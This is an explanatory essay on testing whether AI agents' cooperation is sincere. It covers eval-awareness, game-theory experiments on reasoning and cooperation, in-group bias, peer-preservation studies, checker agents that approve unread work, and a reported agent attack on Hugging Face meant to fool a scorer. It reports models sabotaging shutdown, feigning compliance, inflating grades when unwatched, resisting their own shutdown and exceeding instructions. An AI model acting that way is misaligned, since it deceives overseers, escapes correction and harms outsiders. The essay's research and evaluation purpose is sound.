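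A model's behaviour also depends on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models are more likely to comply with a request when they think it is a test of their capabilities. Likewise, a model might try to maximise its points in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the game tests its skill, but cooperate if it thinks the game tests its character.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to establish what it believes. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests as tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it was being tested fell from 11 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

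### Tests that could separate the two

**Unobserved choices.** The most direct test compares choices that an agent believes others can see with choices it believes they can't. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five small open models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told the models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous and unrecorded. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more in public than in private, and ordinary chat models 3.9 points more. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect reputation than against those with a slightly lower one.

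A gap like this is evidence of reputation management. The small gap for the chat models isn't evidence of concern for others, because they cooperated only 20 percent of the time when they had no information about their partner's reputation, which left little cooperation for anonymity to remove. In longer games, one of them cooperated more with partners that exploited it than with generous ones.

The agent also has to believe that nobody is watching. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that a person who is told this can reasonably suspect a trick, and in a test the suspicion is correct. A tester could instead say nothing about observers and place the choice in the middle of ordinary work, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that a capable model may still notice the test. The tester could also announce that someone will review a certain share of encounters,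 and vary that share. If the agents believe the announcements, a calculating agent will stop cooperating once the share falls below c/F, while a caring agent may continue.

A partner that can't identify the agent or meet it again can't return a favour. If the agent still gives up something it values to help, it isn't doing so for the partner's future help, but it may be doing so for the developer, who can see everything. Refusing to help a stranger doesn't prove that an agent is insincere, because an agent whose only social feeling is guilt over betraying cooperators has no reason to help someone who might be a cheat. The tester should therefore hide the partner's identity but tell the agent how the partner has behaved and what it needs.

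A tester who can't make an agent believe that it is unobserved can keep the observers the same and raise the cost of helping until the agent stops. By the formula above, the agent stops when the cost reaches s·b + q·F, so a high limit might mean that it cares about its partner or that it values its reputation highly.

A tester can distinguish the caring agent from the calculating one by changing the partner's gain, b. If b rises from 3 to 6, the caring agent in the table will accept an extra cost of 1.5, while the calculating agent's limit won't move. The public record should show only whether the agent helped, so that observers can't give extra credit for greater help. The tester should also repeat the comparison with different wording and payoffs, because Han and colleagues found that rescaling the payoffs alone can change how often a language model cooperates. Even then, an agent that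 follows a rule to help where it does the most good would look the same as one that cares.

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could tell test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models examined. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that they recognised a particular test or that their answers depended on it.

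Donnelly and colleagues tested whether methods that read a model's internal activity can detect when it recognises a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten probes and two other ways of reading the model's internal activity, none of which relied on knowing what the symbol meant. No method reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, to recognise tests.

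Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity so that it treats a test as real use. If the model then cooperates less, its cooperation probably depended on being watched. If it cooperates just as much, its cooperation may be sincere, or the alteration may have missed whatever the model uses to recognise observers. No method yet identifies concern for others directly.

### Whether scrutiny favours sincerity

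One reply to these worries is that hiding a motive takes effort. A pretender has to work out who is watching, keep its story consistent and avoid mistakes. If others watch closely enough, cooperating all the time may be easier than pretending.

In the earlier example, if others watch 30 percent of encounters, an agent that cooperates only when it notices an observer can miss more than half of the observers and still do better than one that always cooperates. If they watch 90 percent, an agent that spots every observer gains only 0.1 per encounter over one that always cooperates, and an agent that misses more than about 3 percent of them does worse. Close monitoring and heavy penalties can therefore make pretending a worse strategy than always cooperating, even for a skilled pretender.

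But scrutiny can also favour better concealment. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes their own story gives off fewer signs of lying. Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94 percent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An AI might similarly make a sincere report that a plan is good for people because it has learned to see its plans that way.

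Hiding a motive may also be easier for an AI than for a person. It doesn't blush or fidget, and it may need little extra effort to recognise tests, because that skill seems to come with general ability. The chance of being challenged doesn't guarantee honesty either. Even when the bidders in Ying and colleagues' study could question one another's claims, at least 80 percent of sessions contained a falsehood.

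Developers can test an AI in ways they could not test a person. They can run the same model through thousands of slightly different situations and look for the few in which it defects. If the training reward reflects what the agent actually did in every episode, the agent gains nothing by learning to detect observers. Doing so can earn it more reward when the scoring fails in cases the agent can learn to recognise, as when an automatic checker accepts a false proof.

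Removing the gaps in monitoring would favour an agent that always cooperates, whatever its reason. The agent might care about its partners, follow a rule, or have learned that it gains nothing by pretending to cooperate. If the monitoring later stops but training continues, an agent that cooperates for the last reason could learn to pretend.

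## Testing whether reasoning weakens cooperation

An agent may also stop cooperating because it thinks for longer before it acts, even if its training and monitoring stay the same. Someone who helps a stranger with a suitcase rarely works out whether the favour will be returned, but if they did, they might notice that they will never see the stranger again. The social heuristics hypothesis in psychology holds that people cooperate by habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that deliberation lets them notice when it doesn't. Reasoning models deliberate in writing before they answer. If the hypothesis holds for them, the training that makes them better at mathematics could also make them less cooperative.

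### A model of habit and deliberation

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) turned the hypothesis into an evolutionary model, and *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) extended it. With probability p, an encounter is part of a lasting relationship. Otherwise, it is a single meeting between strangers. A single meeting has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 to give its partner b = 3, so defecting always earns 1 more. In a lasting relationship, two cooperators earn 2 each per round, and every other pairing earns 0, because a cheated partner soon stops helping.

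An agent doesn't know at first which kind of encounter it is in. It can act on intuition, which carries no penalty but makes the same choice in both kinds. Or it can deliberate, which lets it find out and choose accordingly but carries a penalty. The penalty varies at random between 0 and d, since stopping to think is a greater burden on some occasions than on others. Each agent inherits an intuitive choice, a choice for each kind of encounter when it deliberates, and a limit T on the penalty it will accept.

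Suppose that most agents cooperate by intuition, and that when they deliberate they defect only in single meetings. An agent among them that cooperates by intuition gains b − c in lasting relationships and loses c in single meetings, compared with one that defects by intuition. Cooperating is therefore the better habit if

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to p > c/b, or one third with these payoffs. Deliberating helps this agent only by saving it c in single meetings, which make up a share 1 − p of encounters. It should therefore pay at most

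T = c(1 − p).

If p is 0.6, then T is 0.4, and with d = 1 the agent deliberates in 40 percent of encounters. It cooperates in every lasting relationship but in only 60 percent of single meetings, and it defects only after deliberating.

Agents that always defect and never deliberate are also stable, whatever the value of p. In a population split evenly between these defectors and the intuitive cooperators, the cooperators do better when p is above about 0.41. At p = 0.6, the cooperators average a payoff of 0.64 per encounter and the defectors 0.36.

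The model assumes that deliberation never makes mistakes. Bear and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that error-prone deliberation can be worse than none. Suppose 90 percent of encounters belong to lasting relationships and deliberation misjudges one encounter in ten. Among intuitive cooperators, deliberating then gains an agent an average of 0.09 per encounter by letting it defect in single meetings, but loses it 0.18 by making it betray partners it will meet again. An agent that knows this should cooperate out of habit instead of deliberating.

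The direction of the effect also depends on how much payoff agents give up to deliberate. In the original model, selection never favours agents that are selfish by habit and cooperate on reflection. According to a summary in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, such agents can succeed if this amount is usually near the middle of its range instead of spread evenly across it. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) may be a closer comparison for trained AI, because its agents learn by reward. These agents also switched from habitual defection to habitual cooperation once repeated encounters were common enough, but they deliberated more often than agents in other versions of the model.

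### What experiments on people found

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published the best-known evidence on whether reasoning weakens cooperation in 2012. In their public goods game, four people each decided how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Those who decided quickly gave about 15 percentage points more of their money, but the difference falls to 8.6 points when people who didn't keep to their time limit are included.

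Excluding participants who miss a time limit can make hurrying appear to increase giving when it has no effect. Suppose that in both the hurried and unhurried groups, half the people decide quickly and give 80 percent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40 percent. Hurrying changes nobody's decision, so each group averages 60 percent. If the slow people in the hurried group miss the limit and the experimenters exclude them, that group's average rises to 80 percent while the other's stays at 60.

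Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The studies encouraged intuition in different ways, such as giving people a distracting task or asking them to trust their feelings. Intuition raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points in games where defecting always paid more. As the hypothesis predicts, it had no effect in games where cooperating could pay more.

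In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment. When all participants were included, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less than the group that waited. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) defends the hypothesis by pointing out that 66 percent of the hurried participants missed the time limit, so most of them weren't really hurried. It also cites a later experiment that solved this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure.

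In 2020, critics published an updated meta-analysis of 82 experiments that found an overall effect on cooperation of 2.2 points. Most of this came from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. These raised cooperation by about 15 points, but participants may have taken "use your heart" as a request to be nice. Without these six experiments, the effect was 1 point, which could easily be chance. They also found no sign that the effect was larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions.

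| Evidence | Effect of intuition on cooperation, everyone included | Only those who followed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 time-pressure experiment | 8.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Rand's 2016 meta-analysis | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 2017 replication in 21 laboratories | −0.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 2020 meta-analysis | 2.2 points | – |
| 2020 meta-analysis without emotion instructions | 1.0 points | – |

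Other experiments suggest that reasoning can support cooperation. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that people cooperated less when they had to do a second mental task at the same time. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish, and attributes this to people needing a moment's thought to recognise that an unfamiliar game resembles everyday cooperation. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combined 60 experiments on simple giving, where the recipient has no decision to make, and found that encouraging intuition over deliberation had practically no overall effect.

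Hurrying people therefore changes their cooperation by perhaps a point or two on average, if at all. An experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a 1-point effect. The model may still correctly explain why cooperative habits evolve, but human experiments give little reason to expect that an agent will cooperate much less when it thinks more.

### Language models in a single round

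The effects in language models have been far larger. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a single round of a public goods game. Each of four players had 100 points to keep or contribute, and the game doubled the contributions and split them equally among the four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

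GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once. When Li and Shirado had it write five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it was 33 percent. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, with 100 trials of each game:

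| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Most of these pairs compare different models, so training may explain part of the gap. Claude's extended thinking is a setting on the same model, and its cooperation hardly fell. GPT-4o's large drop also came from a single model, but the instructions may have contributed to it. They left everything else about the game "uncertain", including any future interaction, and GPT-4o drew up its own list of steps to work through. In one trial, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so GPT-4o had adopted self-interest as a goal before it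 started working through the steps.

### Language models over many rounds

If reasoning only helps a model notice when cooperating isn't in its interest, it should do little harm in long relationships. Li and Shirado tested groups of four over ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20 percent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the game would be repeated, so the models couldn't plan for later rounds from the start and could only react once another round arrived.

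*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a better chance to sustain cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In every round, each copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, both with a common pot that multiplied contributions by 1.6. Members of one group received another 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent this way either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. If all seven copies joined that group and contributed their first 20 tokens, each would earn 52 tokens per round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

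Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 tokens (GPT-4o) and 18.7 (Llama 3.3 70B), close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same kind of choice. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and it gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of its decisions. One of its explanations was that giving nothing would maximise its payoff in a group without punishment.

However, o3-mini, the only model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested at several reasoning settings, cooperated more at higher settings. It contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, in which cooperation fluctuated erratically. The agents in that run earned 37 tokens per round, less than they would have earned if none of them had contributed anything or punished or rewarded anyone.

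Reasoning can make newer models cooperate more selectively. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. A generous partner always repaid cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more itself. The newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all reason. They cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds overall, compared with roughly 43 to 57 percent for a group of older models without reasoning. The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners but only 18 percent of the time with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated with generous partners 74 percent of the time.

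In the last round, after many rounds with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, when there was no future cooperation left to protect. Claude always cooperated, while Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression. GPT-5.2 behaved as the model of habit and deliberation would predict for an agent that deliberates. Claude's behaviour shows that a model can reason in every round and still cooperate in the last one. Claude may have cooperated out of concern for its partner, or only because it was copying the partner's last move, a rule it mentioned in some of its explanations.

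de Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice. The older models still cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they copied a hostile partner or distrusted its reputation, but the newer ones did so every time. The newer models still did better than the older ones when they had less room to think, so some of the improvement probably came from training. The two generations also differ in size and safety training, and de Melo and colleagues call for a test that switches reasoning on and off within one model.

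Cooperation can also collapse without written reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), researchers switched off written reasoning and varied how many past rounds the models could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round, but in 25 percent when it could see 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round, whatever the history length. Anyone who compares short and long deliberation therefore has to keep the number of visible past rounds the same.

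### What a fall in cooperation could mean

The resemblance between reasoning models and the calculating agents in Bear and Rand's model is weaker evidence than it looks, because an AI model that defects after reasoning might be doing one of three things.

A model that defects after reasoning may be repeating a textbook answer. Many economics courses teach that a rational player defects in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to recognise the game and recall that answer. Its defection would then be weak evidence of how it treats a colleague's request for help, unless it recognises the same structure there.

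The model may have treated the game as a test of skill, because training on problems with a correct answer may lead a model to treat the highest score as the correct answer. Li and Shirado offer a related explanation, which they didn't test. They suggest that human feedback taught the models to give, while researchers developed reasoning techniques partly for games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

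Reasoning may instead reveal what the model values. An agent that gives others' payoffs a weight of s, as in the sympathy formula, can reason carefully and still cooperate. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, giving costs 100 points and brings the partner 200, so it is worthwhile if s is above one half. In their public goods game, contributing costs 50 points and brings the other three players 150 in total, so it is worthwhile if s is above one third. A careful reasoner with s = 0.4 would defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. The o1 model cooperated 16 percent of the time in the first and 20 percent in the second, which gives no sign that it was weighing others' gains in this way.

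A tester can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a model defects in the original game but cooperates when the same payoffs appear in an unfamiliar story, it was probably repeating the textbook answer. To find out whether it misunderstood the task, the tester can run the game with no stated goal, with an instruction to earn as many points as possible, and with an instruction to do what the model thinks is right. If the first two versions produce the same behaviour and the third produces much more cooperation, the model probably assumed that it should maximise its own points when no goal was stated. If it defects in all three versions and in the story, it may give others' payoffs little weight.

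A model's written reasons can help researchers choose which explanation to test, but they can't show which one is correct. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o sorted the agents' written reasons by type. Agents whose cooperation grew gave cooperative arguments far more often than those whose cooperation collapsed. But a model may write its reasons to fit a choice it would have made anyway.

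### How reasoning can support cooperation

Reasoning can show an agent what it would lose later by betraying a partner. With the usual payoffs, an agent that betrays a tit-for-tat partner gains 1 point now but loses 3 in the next round if it wants to restore cooperation. An agent that looks only at the current round will miss the later loss.

People also judge actions by asking "What if everybody did that?" In 2020, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied this kind of moral reasoning, called universalisation, with stories about a lake. A fisher wants to use a new hook that catches more fish. One extra hook does no harm, but if many people used it the fish would die out. People judged it less acceptable to use the hook when many others also wanted to. The question is whether the fisher is claiming a privilege that not everyone could have. It isn't a prediction that others will follow, because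 the fisher's choice needn't change what anyone else does.

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each player has 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if everyone keeps their points. For a group of identical models, asking what would happen if everyone acted alike may come close to forecasting what they will do, because the reasoning that leads one copy to keep its points will probably lead the others to do the same. A designer could train a model to ask this question and give some weight to the answer, as the moral player described earlier does.

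But the answer depends on who counts as everybody. Suppose each of four AI agents can take a shortcut that gains it 1 point but takes 5 from a person outside the group. If all four take it, each gains 1 and the person loses 20. An agent that considers only the effects on the four will approve. The agent also has to describe its act honestly, since "everybody breaks promises" and "everybody breaks promises that no longer suit anyone" lead to different conclusions.

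Reasoning can also extend an agent's concern, for example from people nearby to strangers abroad, though Soares worries that it might instead lead an AI to drop its sympathy. Most of the games above can't show which happens because they include no outsiders.

One of Li and Shirado's games comes closer to testing for concern for others. One player took points from another, and the model could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the taker. The reasoning model o1 did so in 59 percent of trials and GPT-4o in 98 percent, but the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more often than the non-reasoning versions. Punishing the taker doesn't compensate the victim, so the game provides only indirect evidence of concern.

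### A test that isolates reasoning

A better experiment would vary only how much a model reasons. It would use a single version of the model and allow it, for example, 0, 200, 1,000 or 5,000 words of reasoning. The model would decide what to write, because a prescribed list of steps can steer it towards self-interest. In a control condition, the model would write an equally long text on an unrelated subject before choosing whether to cooperate. If this reduced cooperation just as much, the length of the text would matter more than the reasoning in it.

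Switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training that taught a model to reason. Developers who have saved versions from before and after that training should compare them as well, with written reasoning off in both. Otherwise they could miss a change in the model's quick answers.

Each amount of reasoning needs at least three games:

- a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where the model knows it will never meet the partner again;
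- a repeated version, with a stated 80 percent chance of another round after each one;
- a game where cooperating always earns more.

The instructions should state whether there will be more rounds and give the choices neutral names, such as J and K, in random order. They should avoid words like "opponent", "partner" and "win", which suggest how to behave. The tester should also vary the payoffs and, after the model chooses, ask it what each combination of choices would have earned, to check that it understood the game. In the repeated version, the scripted players should include one that reciprocates and one that always defects.

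The habit hypothesis predicts that reasoning will reduce cooperation in the single-round game, but not in the repeated game with a reciprocating player or in the game where cooperating always scores higher. If cooperation falls in all three, long reasoning is probably either confusing the model or making it treat every game as a contest. If it falls only with the player that always defects, the model is learning to protect itself, which most designers would want. A model that keeps cooperating in the single-round game however long it reasons has passed the hardest of these tests, but it should also be tested with the unfamiliar story, in case it has only learned the approved answer to a famous game.

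A modest effect is easy to miss with too few trials. A fall in the cooperation rate from 96 to 33 percent is obvious in 100 trials, but a tester needs about 140 trials at each reasoning length to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 85 percent. In repeated games, each game counts as one trial, because a single early defection can determine every round that follows.

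## Testing whether cooperation among AI agents extends to people

An agent could pass every test described so far and still treat people badly, because most of the games involve nobody outside the group of players. Hendrycks expects AI systems to be more loyal to one another than to us. Animals and people cooperate most within their own groups, which is some reason to take that prediction seriously.

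### Why evolved cooperation tends to stop at a group boundary

Reciprocity and reputation reward helping only among individuals who deal with one another. Villagers therefore gain less by helping a passing traveller than by helping a neighbour, even if they have nothing against travellers.

The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed a darker explanation in 2007. Each person in their simulation inherits a tendency to be either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and another to be either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruists give something up to benefit their group, and hostile people miss out on trade with other groups. Altruism and hostility both lower a person's own payoff, so selection within a group works against them.

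Hostile people provoke wars, and people who are both hostile and altruistic will risk their lives fighting in them. Groups with more of these fighters tend to win and settle the losers' land with their own descendants, so altruism and hostility could spread together, although neither could have spread alone. In the simulations, populations usually ended up either warlike and generous to their own members, or peaceful and selfish. People who were both generous and tolerant, as a designer would want an AI to be, did badly.

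In a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu found that people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). At that size, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider about 59 percent of the time. Favouritism was weaker when the recipient had no decision to make (d = 0.19) than in games where each player's result depended on the other (d = 0.42). This suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect more from them in return.

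The meta-analysis also found that people favoured insiders but showed little sign of punishing outsiders. In a 2008 experiment by Nir Halevy and colleagues, people could help their own group with or without harming a rival group, and most chose to help without doing harm. Both results count against the idea that in-group cooperation needs hostility. Laboratory games with small stakes can't settle whether war shaped human altruism thousands of years ago, and anthropologists disagree about how common war was then. But the games do show that a group boundary can exist without hatred. AI agents might likewise harm people simply by failing to consider them.

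### Whether copies of a model are relatives

Two copies of a model have the same weights. If this puts their relatedness close to 1, kin selection favours helping whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, so a copy should give up 1 unit of benefit to give another copy 1.1. Few animals have relatives this close, but some aphids are clones of one another, and they produce soldiers that die defending the colony.

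However, relatedness is more than similarity. It measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the helper's trait than the average competitor is. Suppose that copies of a model make up a share m of all the competing agents, and a share h of the agents that those copies help. Then

r = (h − m)/(1 − m).

If half of the competitors are copies and they help only each other, r is 1. If they help whomever they meet, h is also ½ and r falls to 0. If they mean to help only each other but a quarter of their help goes to other agents by mistake, r is ½, and b must be more than twice c. Copies therefore need a way to recognise each other or to meet mostly each other. If all the competitors are copies, there is no variation for selection to act on.

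It also matters who loses when the copies gain. If an agent gives up 1 unit to bring a copy 3, the pair gains 2. Their model spreads if this lets them take computing time from a rival model, but it gains nothing if they take that time from other copies of themselves.

More fundamentally, the comparison may fail because training need not reward copying at all. Suppose several copies train together and each is rewarded only for its own result. A copy that gives up 1 to help another lowers its own score, so training makes helping less likely in all of them. The recipient scores higher, but training reinforces whatever it did, such as asking for help, so helping fades even though r is 1. If the designer rewards the group's total instead, agents will learn to help each other whether or not they are copies. After release, people decide how many copies to run, so copies that help each other at a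 customer's expense will spread only if the customer doesn't notice or can't leave.

Kin selection would produce loyalty between copies of an AI system if systems competed to multiply and copies could find one another. This doesn't mean that today's models have such loyalty.

### Agents in arbitrary groups

Models might favour their own group anyway, because they learned from human writing. In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into groups on a trivial basis and found that they gave more money to members of their own group. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment with 64 language model agents in two groups.

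Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options. The options ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other, with roughly fair splits in the middle. The researchers used choices between recipients from the same group as a baseline, because the agents then had no group to favour. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents shifted towards options that favoured their own group. This happened in all three versions of the task, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

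Wang and colleagues then told the agents that the other group was entirely human. The bias vanished, and the agents chose options near the middle. But the bias returned when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with a human. The researchers suggest that models absorb favouritism from human data, and also learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which they apply only when they believe a human is present.

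The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The word "human" might also have made the agents suspect a test of fairness. The agents gave up nothing of their own, so the task measures favouritism rather than willingness to help. The bias appeared between two groups of AI agents, so it can't have been loyalty to AI in general. Still, the uncertain case matters in practice, because agents often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages they receive.

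### Models that protected other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task that conflicted with keeping another AI model running. They described the two models' past interactions but never asked the tested model to protect the other. All eight sometimes did so anyway, working against the user by making deliberate errors, interfering with shutdown or pretending to comply.

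Models protected cooperative peers more, at rates of up to 99 percent, which looks like reciprocity. But they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, which reciprocity wouldn't explain. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded a peer honestly when they thought humans were watching but inflated its scores when they thought nobody was.

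Fortune also reports research from Google DeepMind in which models hardly tried to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Prompts may therefore produce such behaviour. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation study, says that her team's prompts contained no such language.

The presence of a peer also changes how models protect themselves. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models faced decisions about shutdown. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown 1 percent of the time without a peer in the scenario and 43 percent with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2 and 83 percent. Concern for the peer doesn't obviously explain why a model would try harder to save itself. Some of the four models worked around the instruction, some refused on principle and some complied fully.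 For a developer, open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, because people can see it and overrule it.

### Pairs that stopped checking each other

Developers often have one agent check another's work, which protects people only if the checker is willing to reject it. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied pairs of agents that each did a sequence of ten tasks and checked their partner's work. The agents had to reject any work whose complete log they hadn't read. The logs were too long to send, so this rule required them to reject everything. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that, across ten models, both agents eventually approved each other's work without the log in 93.6 percent of the sequences.

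The reward encouraged this, because the pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, whether or not the checker had seen any evidence. If a partner's work is correct with probability p, approving it blindly earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). In Luo and colleagues' runs, p was about 0.87, so approving earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting, as the rule required, earned 1.3. The agents obeyed the rule at first. After being told several times that they had wrongly rejected good work, they wrote themselves notes that loosened the rule, and then began approving work without evidence.

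But reward can't be the whole explanation. Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* reports that the researchers also rewarded approval itself. An agent that wanted points, or wanted to help its partner, should then have approved even more often. Instead, joint rule-breaking by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 percent to zero. The newspaper concludes that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as judging the work correctly. Luo and colleagues also cite a study in which agents kept approving unchecked work after the incentive was gone and they had a new partner. This suggests a habit and rules out attachment to one particular partner.

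A designer might fine agents for approving bad work. But the fine has to grow as the partner becomes more reliable. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the additional fine for approving bad work has to exceed

(4p − 2)/(1 − p),

which is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95. Luo and colleagues instead took a point away for any approval without the log, right or wrong, and rewarded correct verdicts based on it. This training reduced joint rule-breaking in Qwen3.6-27B from 65 percent of rounds to 1 percent, with no detectable loss of skill at the tasks. The trained agent also held out against an untrained partner, approving without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 percent for an untrained agent in its place. Whatever first led the agents to cover for each other, a reward that served the absent user's interest largely stopped it.

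### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some 700 of about 1,200 agents on a shared message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, an incident that nobody had designed as an experiment on cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Many of the agents' tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

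Some agents ran experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their task, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiter agents looked for volunteers with little time left and pressured those who hesitated. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off. After a reminder that the result could help hundreds of others, it decided that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead.

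These sacrifices are smaller than they seem. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing and gives it up to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.02 of a pass, and the others gain 3 passes in total. An agent that gave the others' success just 1 percent of the weight it gave its own would still make this sacrifice. In one actual case, an agent that still had a chance of passing abandoned its experiment because the risk to its own task was too high for so small a benefit.

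Wijk and colleagues had AI agents sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, but they also found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and didn't seem to free-ride on the others.

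The agents showed much less concern for outsiders. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, and most carried on. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. By contrast, about a quarter of the 100 agents in DeepMind's study became whistleblowers. The investigators found little reasoning about deceiving people, as opposed to automatic systems. The agents seem to have been mostly indifferent to the people affected, which matches the human evidence on favouritism better than Choi and Bowles's warriors do.

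The evidence has serious gaps. About 95 percent of the agents were instances of an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't run themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although the other 5 percent of the agents were instances of that model and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it read about. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If the boards helped them earn reward, training may have taught them to cooperate in this way.

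### Five explanations

**Loyalty to AIs** would explain why models protected even uncooperative peers. It fits the minimal-group experiment poorly, because agents loyal to AIs should have given the human group less, but the agents in the experiment gave it about the same.

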